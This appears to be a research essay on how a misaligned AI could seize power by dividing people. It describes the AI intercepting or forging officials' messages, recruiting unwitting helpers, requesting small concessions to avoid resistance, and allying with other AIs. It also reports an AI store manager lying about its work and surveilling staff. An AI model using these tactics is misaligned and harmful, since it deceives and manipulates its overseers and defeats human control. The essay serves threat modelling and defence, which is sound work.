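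The inequality would also apply to a misaligned AI. Such an AI would have an easier start than a company, because a company's opponents know that it exists and roughly what it wants. If an AI hid its aims, most people would be naive or complacent without any campaign to make them so. The AI would also need to win over only one member, since any member can veto the merger.

But the veto rule in Park and Tegmark's model removes the fear of resisting alone, which is central to Weingast's problem, because nobody contributes unless everyone has agreed. Talking to each other could help people in this model by correcting their beliefs about the threat, whereas the students already understood the threat and benefited from learning about each other. An AI could interfere with either kind of conversation.

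### When the divider carries the messages

Most of the students who sent messages had a private channel that the leader could not interfere with. Officials who rely on an AI to sort, summarise and draft their email may not have one. Suppose a defence official in the earlier example of the two ministries writes to a colleague at the interior ministry, proposing that both ministries stop using the system. The AI could read the message, withhold it or change it.

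From reading it, the AI would learn whom to win over or discredit, much as leaders in the 2007 experiment learned whom to rob. Speed would make this more effective. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2024) models people who can act at different random times while someone else can pay to punish them. If the punisher reacts quickly enough to each act, nobody coordinates in the only equilibrium, however small the punisher's budget. An AI could respond to the defence official within seconds, perhaps before the colleague had opened the message. It would still need some way to hurt the official, and an AI without a state behind it might have only embarrassing emails to use.

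Punishment also stops working once enough people have joined a protest. Jehiel and Leduc (2026), in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, found that a government does best to delay repression until the last moment when it would still deter people. If protesters can't see how many others have joined, the government may wait even longer to keep them uncertain, and the protest may grow past the point where punishment deters anyone. An AI that made every critic feel alone could make the same mistake, because it would have to avoid punishing people visibly, and the number of critics might grow in the meantime.

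If the AI only failed to deliver messages, its opponents would be in the same position as the students who could not communicate. Forging messages could leave them worse off. The students' promises were useful because a selfish beneficiary had nothing to gain by lying, but a forger has a lot to gain. By changing "I will resist" to "I won't", an AI could persuade the interior official to give up on a willing ally. The experiments suggest that this could matter a lot, since joint resistance followed 59% of the time when both promised it and 2% when only the victim did. Part of that gap exists because the beneficiaries who promised were more willing to resist anyway, so a forged refusal would have a smaller effect than the gap suggests. The AI could also forge a promise to resist, so that the interior official acts alone, suffers the consequences, and is less likely to trust the next promise.

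Forgery works best while nobody suspects it. People who suspect it can ignore their messages, which leaves them in roughly the same position as people who can't communicate. They can also check whether their messages are real by comparing them in person. Two officials who compare their emails over lunch may discover that they agree and that something has been altering their correspondence. The tampering would be much stronger evidence against the AI than either had before. To prevent this, the AI would have to control or watch every way the officials could reach each other, including in person. This would be easier if they worked in different countries and had never met.

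The AI might not need to block all conversation. Cason and co-authors studied groups competing for a prize and found that competition was more aggressive and less efficient when the members of only one group could talk among themselves than when neither group could, and worse still when both could. Groups still voted to allow this communication, even though it lowered their payoffs. The AI could therefore encourage each ministry to talk freely internally and interfere only with messages between the two.

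The experiments give stronger support to the claim that private communication hurts a divider than to the claim that an AI could reverse the effect. Messages reduced abuse at all four group lengths, and communication also helped when groups made the decisions. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because each version had only six or eight sessions of nine people and the results varied widely. In the 50-round version with messages, leaders robbed someone in 10% of the later rounds in one session and in 94.4% in another. The players were Purdue students, typically playing for a total of $25 to $40. They knew every payoff, saw what the leader had done, and could be certain that two resisters were enough. Officials facing a misaligned AI might know none of these things, and officials who don't realise that anyone is dividing them have no reason to message each other.

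The evidence for a reversal is weaker. When leaders could read messages, they did use them to choose victims. This is direct evidence about surveillance, though the leaders were human students and the stakes were small. None of these experiments let a leader forge or delete a message, so that part of the argument relies on theory. Cason and Mui planned a further experiment in which leaders could pay for a chance to see the responders' messages. Letting leaders also pay to change the messages would test the danger from an AI more directly.

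People who expect an AI to interfere with their messages can prepare so that they need to say less in a crisis. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) asked how ordinary people can punish wrongdoing together without a central authority to organise them. They argued that people need a shared rule for deciding what deserves punishment, and that the rule must be public, clear and stable. For example, two ministries could agree in advance, on paper, that both will switch an AI off if either finds it altering messages. If hundreds of people had already read the rule, the AI could not quietly rewrite it. It could still argue that a software fault had altered the message, and the ministries would have to decide whether to believe it.

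## Human intermediaries who defect or leak

An AI that could rewrite every message between two ministries would still need someone in one of them to sign contracts. That person could refuse, or sign and then go to the police. The risk to the AI grows with the number of people who know the plan and how long they must keep quiet. Human conspiracies give some idea of how fast it grows, but the evidence is incomplete because it leaves out conspiracies that were never discovered.

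### Four kinds of failure

A helper can refuse an instruction, inform on the AI, give the plan away by accident, or use the position for personal ends.

Refusals usually come from conscience or fear. An engineer may think it wrong to disable an alarm, or may expect to go to prison for it. Soldiers have refused to fire on crowds for both reasons. The AI can get around a refusal if someone else will do the job, but the person who refused now knows what it asked for. If it has to approach five engineers to find one who agrees, the other four will also know about the request.

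Informers have various motives. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, acted from conscience when he exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972. Its researchers had withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for about 25 years. Other people inform for a reward, or because they fear a colleague will do it first. Rivalry can also turn a helper into an informer. Nguza Karl-i-Bond, who had been Mobutu's prime minister, published a book against him after going into exile.

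Human intermediaries can expose an operation by accident, simply because they are lazy. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian influence campaign in Latin America. Its operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, so OpenAI could read about the campaign in their own words. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, said that the operators had been trying to do less work and that this helped get them caught (KJZZ, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). OpenAI exposed an Iranian campaign at the same time, in which invented Western journalists pitched articles to real news outlets. Some of these journalists had social media accounts, and in at least one case the platform's settings showed that the accounts were in Iran (CNA, *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence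 operation*).

The Russian operators also served their own interests. According to CNA, they asked ChatGPT to find local incidents they could claim credit for, even if they had played no part in them. An AI that can't check what happened locally would depend on reports from helpers like these, and a helper who invents results can ruin a plan without opposing it. A defence minister who used the AI to make himself dictator would be serving himself on a much larger scale.

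Idleness is a milder problem, and current AI agents are bad at dealing with it. The habitually late employee at Luna's shop kept the job for months because Luna lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Luna recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory. In July 2026 an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded no problem, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). These are failures of memory and attention, so a more capable AI would probably supervise people better.

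### The arithmetic of secrecy

Suppose each helper who knows the plan has the same chance p of leaking it in any month, whatever the others do. A plan with n such helpers then stays secret for T months with probability

(1 − p)^(nT).

The exponent is the number of person-months of silence the plan needs, which is 18 for three helpers over six months and 480 for 20 helpers over two years.

| Chance that a helper leaks in a month | 3 helpers, 6 months | 20 helpers, 24 months |
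|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 62% |
| 1% | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 40% | almost 0 |

If each helper has a 1% chance of leaking each month, the plan is more likely than not to have leaked after 69 person-months. An AI can reduce the number of person-months by using fewer people or by working faster. If it could finish the two-year plan in two months, the same 20 helpers would have a 67% chance of keeping the secret.

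The formula assumes that all the AI's helpers are equally likely to leak and that their leak rate is known. Suppose instead that they all share an unknown rate, which is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a month. The average is still 1%, but the plan with 20 helpers now has a 31% chance of staying secret, because it has a 62% chance at the lower rate. Very small probabilities from this formula therefore deserve some suspicion.

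### Grimes's three secrets

The 1% is only an illustration. The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate a real figure, because he wanted to show that a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. In his model, N people know a secret and each has a chance p per year of giving it away. Leaks occur at a rate of φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N per year, and the chance that the secret is out after t years is

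L = 1 − e^(−φt).

This gives nearly the same answers as the simpler formula for small groups, but it underestimates the chance of exposure for very large ones. Since φ can't exceed 1, it implies that a secret known to everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

Grimes took his data from three scandals. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The others were the Tuskegee study and the misleading forensic work at the FBI that Frederic Whitehurst, an agent in its laboratory, exposed in the 1990s. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest p consistent with that assumption.

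| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. At the highest, the FBI rate, the limit is about 42. The illustration's rate of 1% a month is nearly 500 times the FBI rate. Twenty helpers would have a 99% chance of keeping a secret for two years at the FBI rate, but less than a 1% chance at 1% a month.

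Much of this gap comes from whom Grimes counted. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire staff, and most of them probably knew nothing about the programme. Grimes used large headcounts on purpose, because they lower the estimated leak rate and he wanted assumptions that favoured a moon-landing hoax staying secret. Someone planning a small plot would underestimate the risk of exposure by counting this way. Only 28 FBI analysts did the discredited hair comparisons. If only they are counted, the leak rate rises to 0.44% a year, and the 20 helpers' chance of lasting two years without a leak falls to about 84%.

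Choosing secrets that came out pushes the estimate the other way. Grimes accepted that this might make his leak rate too high, but thought his large headcounts more than made up for it. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, replies that the size of the bias is unknown because nobody can count the secrets that people have kept. He also builds on the philosopher Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the three scandals had not taken part in them. Whitehurst reported fraud by others in his laboratory, and Buxtun learned about Tuskegee through his job. So Grimes's figures may reflect how often colleagues notice and object more than how often conspirators betray each other. An AI that had won over one official in a ministry could be exposed by anyone who shared an office with that official.

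Grimes also assumed that one leak is enough, but his own cases contradict this. In 2006, seven years before Snowden, the technician Mark Klein alleged that AT&T was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Congress got involved, but little changed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also spoke out without much effect. Hagen points out that Snowden succeeded because he had proof. Before Buxtun succeeded, a group of Black professionals had sent an editorial about Tuskegee to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but it had no effect.

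An informer who tells the police that an AI is plotting against the government might well sound like a crank, but would often have messages and payment records that the company running the AI could compare with its own logs. The company could then switch the system off without first convincing the public. The informer would be much less likely to be believed if nobody kept logs or if the AI could alter them.

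A late leak may not help at all. Hagen notes that many plots need to stay secret only until they have achieved their purpose. Buxtun's revelation still mattered after 25 years because the government could end the study and people could hold the government to account, whereas nobody could stop an AI or hold it to account after a takeover.

Five weeks after publication, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed an error that matters for any plotter who thinks of getting rid of helpers. His original formula was valid only if the number of conspirators stayed constant. In an example with 5,000 conspirators, half of whom disappeared every ten years, it put the chance of exposure at a peak of 12% after 14 years and then let it fall. That can't be right, because the chance that a secret has already come out never goes down. The corrected formula adds up the risk over time:

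L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt).

In the same example, the chance of exposure now rises towards about 30%. So an AI that dropped its helpers one by one would slow the growth of the risk but could not undo the risk already accumulated. Grimes also expected that removing conspirators rapidly would frighten the rest and make each more likely to talk. The correction did not change his main conclusions because they were about groups of constant size.

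### Cartels, corporate frauds and coups

Price-fixing cartels are a better comparison for a small group of knowing helpers, because the members have committed a crime together and can all prove it. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught*, estimated that the chance of US federal authorities catching a cartel in any given year was at most 13% to 17%. The estimate is an upper limit because they could study only cartels that were eventually caught. If we guess that about ten people know of a typical cartel, a 15% annual chance is equivalent to about 1.6% per person. At that rate, 20 helpers would have roughly even odds of keeping the secret for two years. The rate includes cartels discovered in other ways, such as through customer complaints, so the rate for insiders alone would be lower.

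The law can make insiders much more willing to talk. In 1993 the US Department of Justice strengthened its leniency programme, under which the first company to confess can escape prosecution. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, estimated that this raised the rate of cartel detection by about 60% and lowered the rate of cartel formation by about as much. Undiscovered cartels can't be observed, so Miller inferred both changes from the timing of discoveries.

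Leniency works by starting a race to inform. Suppose a helper values success at 1, exposure by somebody else at -4, and informing first at 0. The helper then does better by keeping quiet only if the chance that somebody else will inform is below one in five. With a leak rate of 1% a month, that chance is 11% for a member of the group of three and 99% for a member of the group of 20. Everyone in the larger group has a reason to inform first, so the group should be exposed even sooner than the secrecy formula implies. A government could start such a race among an AI's helpers by promising immunity to the first one who reports the AI.

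Money also affects whether people report wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries, where few had much to gain. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

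These percentages cover only frauds that were discovered. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that about two in three stay hidden. Their evidence came from the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen. Its clients had to find new auditors, who looked at the books unusually closely. If the estimate is roughly right, most frauds at large companies stay hidden even though at least a few employees must know about them.

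Coup plotters seem to do worse, perhaps because they have to approach officers whose loyalties they can't be sure of. McGowan (2003), in *African Military Coups d'État, 1956–2001*, counted 80 successful coups, 108 failed attempts and 139 reported plots in sub-Saharan Africa, so more than four in ten known conspiracies ended before anyone moved against the government. The count doesn't distinguish plots betrayed by insiders from those the security services found themselves. It also leaves out plots that the conspirators quietly dropped, and may include some that never existed, because governments can accuse rivals of plotting to justify arresting them.

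None of these datasets gives a leak rate that applies directly to an AI's helpers. Cartel members know each other and expect years of profit, while an AI could keep its helpers from ever meeting. On the other hand, helpers who understood that they were helping to end human control over the world would probably be more likely to have a crisis of conscience than managers who fix the price of cement.

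### Helpers who don't know

One objection is that an AI wouldn't tell its human intermediaries about its plan, and people can't betray a plan they don't know about. Hagen makes the same point about human conspiracies, in which many participants may not know they are taking part.

The operators of the Russian campaign, for example, set up a research organisation called the Social Research Center. Under the false name Mia Clark, they hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI concluded from the available evidence that the staff did not know they were working for Russians. It called the centre the most complex front it had disrupted in two and a half years.

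Elsewhere in the campaign, the operators didn't have to pay anyone. They posed as education officials in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement had sided with the Nazis. Some schools apparently did so and sent back photographs. Polish media reported on one of the events, which led a Polish member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

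OpenAI learned about the centre from reports that the operators had written with ChatGPT, so the people who knew the secret gave it away. A misaligned AI could do without such people, because it could play Mia Clark itself, and it would have no superiors to impress with reports. But like the operators, it would probably be using computers that belonged to somebody else, who could look at what it had written. The case also has the same bias as Grimes's scandals, since fronts that nobody has found could be far more common or far better run.

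AI agents have already hired people, though mostly in experiments. Luna advertised on the jobs site Indeed and held about 20 interviews with its camera off. When one applicant remarked on this, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face, according to News Anyway. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna didn't always tell applicants it was an AI, and that it offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. The agent running Andon Labs' café also advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers by itself, according to Fortune (2026). At the San Francisco shop, a monitoring system alerts the company when Luna breaks its rules, and staff can step in, according to News Anyway.

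RentAHuman has fewer safeguards, and it is harder to tell who the customers are. In *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, The Decoder described some of the first jobs in February 2026, including one offering $100 to hold up a sign that said an AI had paid for it, and judged that the site was probably a gimmick. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings from the same month. About a third came through channels built for software, although a person can use those channels too. The site labelled nearly all the customers human, including every one who used a software channel, so workers had no reliable way of telling whether they were working for an AI. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) found that only 72 of 779 listings from May labelled the customer as an agent or bot, and that these came from 20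 account names.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent able to hire people gains physical abilities it otherwise lacks, such as driving a car. A worker who refuses also seems easy to replace, since the typical listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample had 29 applicants.

Unwitting helpers still pose some risk. They may notice something odd, and because they have nothing to hide, they will happily tell a friend. Suppose each unwitting helper has a 0.1% chance of raising the alarm in any month, a tenth of the rate for a knowing one. With twenty of them, there is a 62% chance that none raises the alarm in two years. But hiding a plan from the people who carry it out usually means cutting it into small pieces, which takes more people. With 200 unwitting helpers, the chance falls back to 0.8%.

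Some jobs are also hard to give to someone who doesn't understand them. A minister who hands the power grid to an AI knows what the signature does, unlike a courier carrying a sealed parcel. The minister may still not know that the AI is misaligned, or may believe that the advice comes from a trusted colleague. So the AI could hide its purpose from its most important helpers more easily than it could hide what they are doing, but the actions alone may alarm a deputy enough to object.

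### Watching the helpers

An AI could also try to deter informers by watching them. Luna has monitored its employees, according to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). Customers on RentAHuman often ask workers for evidence that they have done the job. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of listings required a photograph, 31% required proof of identity and 19% involved repeated checks. Listings labelled as coming from agents or bots were more likely than human ones to require physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75% against 55%). YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats the difference as a hypothesis.

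Checks like these can stop a worker from faking a delivery, but they do much less to stop one from talking about it afterwards. To prevent leaks, the AI would need to know whom its helpers meet and be able to punish them. In the student experiments, people were reluctant to resist because the leader could punish them. An AI might threaten to reveal the crimes a helper had already committed for it. This could work well against a helper acting alone, but it would work badly if the authorities offered immunity, because the helper could remove the threat by confessing.

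Even organizations that are very good at surveillance have failed to prevent leaks. Edward Snowden took documents from the NSA, which specializes in intercepting communications, after the government had already prosecuted the NSA whistleblower Thomas Drake. Fear of punishment may well have kept other NSA employees silent, but nobody can count them. Heavy monitoring also reveals to unwitting helpers that their job is unusual, so an AI that relied on their ignorance would have to watch them discreetly.

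### Replacing people with AI agents

An AI could avoid many of these problems by using other AI agents as intermediaries. Agents can already write letters, move money and negotiate with suppliers. They have no family to confide in, and copies of one system might share its goals. Agents with different goals would have to make deals with each other, which raises the same doubts about whether promises will be kept as deals with people do.

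However, AI agents can be unreliable. According to the OECD, system errors once led Luna to try to hire someone in Afghanistan. Luna has also lied about its own work, so an AI that relied on similar agents might receive reports as unreliable as those of the Russian operators.

Agents also leave records that their operators can read. Operators can question an agent repeatedly or rerun it from the same starting point to see what it does, which they can't do with a human accomplice.

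Physical work remains the hardest part to hand over to other AI agents. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, expects AIs to be "bottlenecked by physical labour", according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026). An AI that left the planning and correspondence to other agents might need only two people, to open doors for it during the final month. Even if both knew everything and each had a 1% chance of leaking, there would be a 98% chance that neither did. But either could still refuse when asked to open a door, and the AI would then have little time to find a replacement.

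## Promises that an AI could not be held to

People who help a misaligned AI take power will want to know what happens to them afterwards. The AI can promise them wealth and safety, but once it has won, it will no longer need their help, and nobody will be able to make it keep its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: both sides would gain from a deal, but one side will later have the power and a reason to break it. They have studied it mainly to explain why countries fight wars that leave both worse off.

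### Why a growing power is hard to trust

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), imagines two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Neither can trust the other to keep a truce. Repeated dealings often make cooperation possible because each side can punish the other for cheating, but here the side that was cheated would be dead and unable to punish anyone.

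Countries face a similar difficulty when one of them is growing stronger. The rising country would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, since its rival might then hold off attacking. The rival would like to believe this, but knows that the rising country could get better terms once it is stronger. In Fearon's model, neither side is mistaken about the other's motives. The declining country may attack without expecting an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

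Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculated how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose fighting destroys a share d of everything at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to go up by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side fights now when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If a war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides want, an expected rise of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to cause that war.

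The following example uses invented numbers to show how this could apply to an AI. Suppose the AI would win a conflict with people 10% of the time today and 60% of the time in a year. The conflict would destroy a fifth of the total, and the winner would take the rest. If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8, or 72% of the total. If they wait, the AI can insist on the 48% it could then expect from fighting, which leaves them 52%. Today the AI expects only 8% from a conflict, so it would accept a permanent 20%, and people would be better off with the other 80% than with a war. But when the AI offers this deal, people know that in a year it could get 48%.

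The problem is worse when the favour makes the other side stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both wanted to avoid. An official would be in a similar position if an AI asked for control of a power grid, because having the grid would make it easier for the AI to take back whatever it had offered in return.

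Under the same theory, an AI could get around this by making only small demands. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which every concession strengthens the side that receives it. If small concessions bring only small gains in strength, the other side never fights, because at each step conceding is no worse for it than fighting. Fighting breaks out only if some concession causes a jump in strength. In Powell's version, a jump has to be at least d/(1 − d) to guarantee a war, which is again 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the total. An AI that asked a ministry for one more database and then one more contract might never make a request that seemed worth a fight. It would have trouble only with things it couldn't get in small pieces, such as control of its own off switch.

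Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that explaining war by a commitment problem is incomplete because it leaves out how fighting solves that problem. Their objection matters for AI too, because if a government shuts down one AI that it can't trust to stay safe as it develops, this solves the problem only until somebody builds another.

### Goldstein's application to AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein uses these models to ask whether people and AIs with conflicting goals could make peace. He limits the question to AIs with roughly human abilities, because a far stronger AI would have no need to bargain with people.

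Goldstein expects AI to produce unusually large and fast shifts in power. More data and computing power improve AI systems fairly predictably, some abilities appear suddenly as the systems grow, and AIs may speed up this progress by improving other AIs. Two of the most likely disputes, over whether an AI may improve itself and whether it must accept an off switch, would also be about power. Even a little self-improvement would make the AI stronger, and an off switch would make it weaker, so it's hard to find a compromise on either that would stay acceptable to both sides.

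His remedies include limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and ruling out self-improvement. He would also consider giving AIs property rights, a role in democratic institutions or even a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that they have more to lose from a war.

Goldstein writes about a conflict between AIs and humanity as a whole, but an AI trying to divide people would have the same difficulty with each ally. The faster its power grew, the less each ally could rely on its promises. But a rising power that expects an attack may strike first, as Goldstein points out, and an AI that can't persuade anyone to share power with it has one fewer reason to avoid force.

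### What doubt does to the price of a bribe

The ruler who kept the farmers and weavers apart could do so because the weavers were sure he would pay. The following calculation is an illustration that drops this assumption, and it doesn't come from Acemoglu and colleagues. Suppose the weavers think the ruler will pay the bribe with probability q. If he doesn't, they get the usual 0.125 that period. With the same numbers as before, they accept if

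q(1 − β) ≥ 0.375 / (0.625 + F),

where β is their discount factor and F is the ruler's foreign aid. The right-hand side is 0.6 without aid and about 0.23 with F = 1. The table shows how confident the weavers must be.

| Discount factor (β) | Lowest q without aid | Lowest q with F = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 38% |
| 0.6 | no q is enough | 58% |
| 0.75 | no q is enough | 92% |

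When F = 1 and β = 0.6, the weavers accept if they think the chance of payment is at least 58%. If they think it is 50%, they refuse unless the ruler finds aid of 1.25. If they think it is 10%, he needs 8.75, nearly nine times what both groups together produce under his rule. A larger bribe is also more tempting to withhold, so q may fall as the offer rises.

That ruler already has power and promises one good period. An AI that is still seeking power would have to promise something for all the years after its takeover. Suppose it offers the weavers an amount R in every period, and they expect 0.125 if it breaks its word. They now get 0.5, so they should help only if R is at least

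0.125 + 0.375/q.

If they give the promise a 50% chance of being kept, R has to be 0.875. At 10% it has to be about 3.9, and at 1% about 38, or 75 times what they have now. Their patience doesn't affect these figures because all the outcomes they compare come after the takeover.

An AI that expected to control far more wealth than any human economy produces could easily promise people 75 times their income. That would outweigh almost any doubt about the promise if people valued money in proportion to its amount, but few would find 75 times their income 75 times as good. If nothing the AI could offer would make the weavers feel more than twice as well off as they are now, they would need to see at least a 43% chance of it keeping its promise before accepting, or at least 50% if they expected to die when it broke its word.

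### Would an AI keep its word?

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people should expect a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to break its deals with them. People sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by cheating, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain as an evolutionary shortcut. A good reputation was useful among neighbours, and a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than an ability to work out when cheating was safe. They doubt that training would give an AI the same shortcut.

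The AI would also have no practical reason to keep its word once nobody could punish it for breaking it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of European colonists who made treaties with Native Americans and broke some of those treaties when the tribes could no longer resist.

Even an honest AI would have trouble making people believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare its position to a used-car dealer's. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one nothing, so a buyer paying $8,000 needs to be at least 80% sure that the car works. Dealers who can tell which customers know nothing about cars can sell the broken ones to those customers. An AI might likewise keep its deals with other AIs that could tell when it was being deceptive, and cheat people who couldn't. It might also promise sincerely but be wrong about what it would later do. It could become something much more intelligent,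 which might feel no more bound by the promise than an adult feels by one made at the age of four.

The prediction about honour is the least certain part of this case, because it depends on what future training methods produce. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their deals and that some human rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously. But in the calculation above, reasonable doubt about whether the AI will keep its promise is enough to make the weavers refuse.

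### Thompson's patient ruler

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion without assuming that the AI is honest or kind. The AI in the paper gives no weight to human welfare, wants resources and is too strong for anyone to punish. It can take everything people have, in which case they will produce less in future, or it can tax them and leave them enough to make work worthwhile.

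Let S be what it gets by taking everything in the first period, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets in every period by taxing. With a discount factor of δ, it prefers to tax if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, suppose that taking everything yields 100 in the first year and 10 a year from then on, while taxing yields 40 every year. The AI taxes if δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind to be more patient than that, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that giving AIs short-term goals to make them safer could therefore backfire.

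The result assumes that plunder reduces what people produce later, that the AI expects to stay in charge long enough to care about that loss, and that human output remains worth having. Thompson defends the last assumption with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if an AI could mine zinc better than people can, its time might be worth more elsewhere, so it would leave the mining to them.

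But people also use land, food and energy, and in the model the AI can't replace them with machines that use these more productively. If machines on the same land would bring in 60 a year instead of 40, after the cost of building them, the AI would do better by replacing the people. A more patient AI would then be more likely to replace them, because it would be more willing to pay for the machines now. Thompson does consider an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them incidentally, and that they might be able to pay it to stop.

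Even if all the assumptions hold, Thompson is describing life after the AI has taken over. The AI he describes might treat people as a rational slave owner would. An ally who believed Thompson would expect heavy taxes but not starvation, and so would be somewhat easier to recruit.

Thompson also suggests that an AI might limit its own power, for example with a fixed tax schedule, because people who trusted the limit would produce more. For the same reason, it might keep its promises to people whose work it still needs, such as miners, but this gives it no reason to keep a promise to a minister whose only contribution was a signature. Human usurpers usually still need soldiers and officials after they win, which helps explain why anyone follows them. An AI that was about to replace its helpers with robots would have to hide this to be as convincing.

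### Who can make the better offer

People can also try to win over AIs. A discussion of this began in July 2025 in the comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong about Vitalik Buterin's criticism of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AIs take over. Lukas Finnveden wrote that several misaligned superintelligences would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils if there were no aligned one. Tom Davidson asked why they would side with each other rather than with some group of people. A single AI that sided with people could report all the others.

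Davidson argued that people could make more believable offers than an AI plotting to seize power, because people can use courts and contracts that they are committed to upholding and the AI can't. The plot also shows the other conspirators that this AI breaks laws and lies, so they have less reason to trust it. Davidson compared this to revolutions whose winners turn on each other after destroying the rule of law.

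Finnveden favoured offering deals to AIs but doubted that people would offer enough. Finnveden put the chance that people would credibly promise AIs a large share of all future resources at less than 50%, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. The AIs also might not need to trust each other, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. If the AIs became capable enough, people probably could not judge which one was telling the truth about the others.

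Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs might be better than people at pursuing useful deals, but replied that a few people could make an offer without waiting for all of humanity. Davidson also argued that an AI that gained little from each additional resource would settle for much less than a large share. Finnveden agreed with this last point but thought a lasting guarantee would need a government, because a few individuals can't give an AI legal rights that others won't later take away.

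Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that one of three misaligned AIs might prefer to defeat the other two with humanity's help and keep 80% of everything, instead of sharing it three ways. Thane Ruthenis replied that people can't make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they couldn't enforce or verify it, and the AI would rig any tool it gave them for checking.

Davidson's argument about lawbreaking also applies to human allies. A minister who knowingly joins an AI's plot has watched it deceive everyone else, and has good reason to expect the same treatment. Finnveden's answer works better between AIs than between an AI and a minister. Two AIs of similar strength might remain able to hurt each other for a long time, while the minister's power over the AI would shrink as the AI grew stronger. The discussion shows where the disagreement lies but can't settle it, because nobody involved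 had data on how AIs bargain over a takeover.

### Alliances between misaligned AIs

The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues more fully for Finnveden's worry. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities or better.) The essay rejects the hope that people could stay in control by using divide and rule themselves, playing several misaligned AIs off against each other.

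One argument is that AIs might be able to read each other's code. They could then jointly build a successor whose goals were a weighted mixture of their own, check that it had those goals, and hand everything over to it. People couldn't join such a deal because they don't know how to write down their own goals or how to recognise them in a machine.

Some mathematical work supports the idea that reading code makes promises believable. Yudkowsky and Soares describe work from 2014 at their institute, MIRI, on programs that read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two versions of FairBot cooperate even if their code is completely different.

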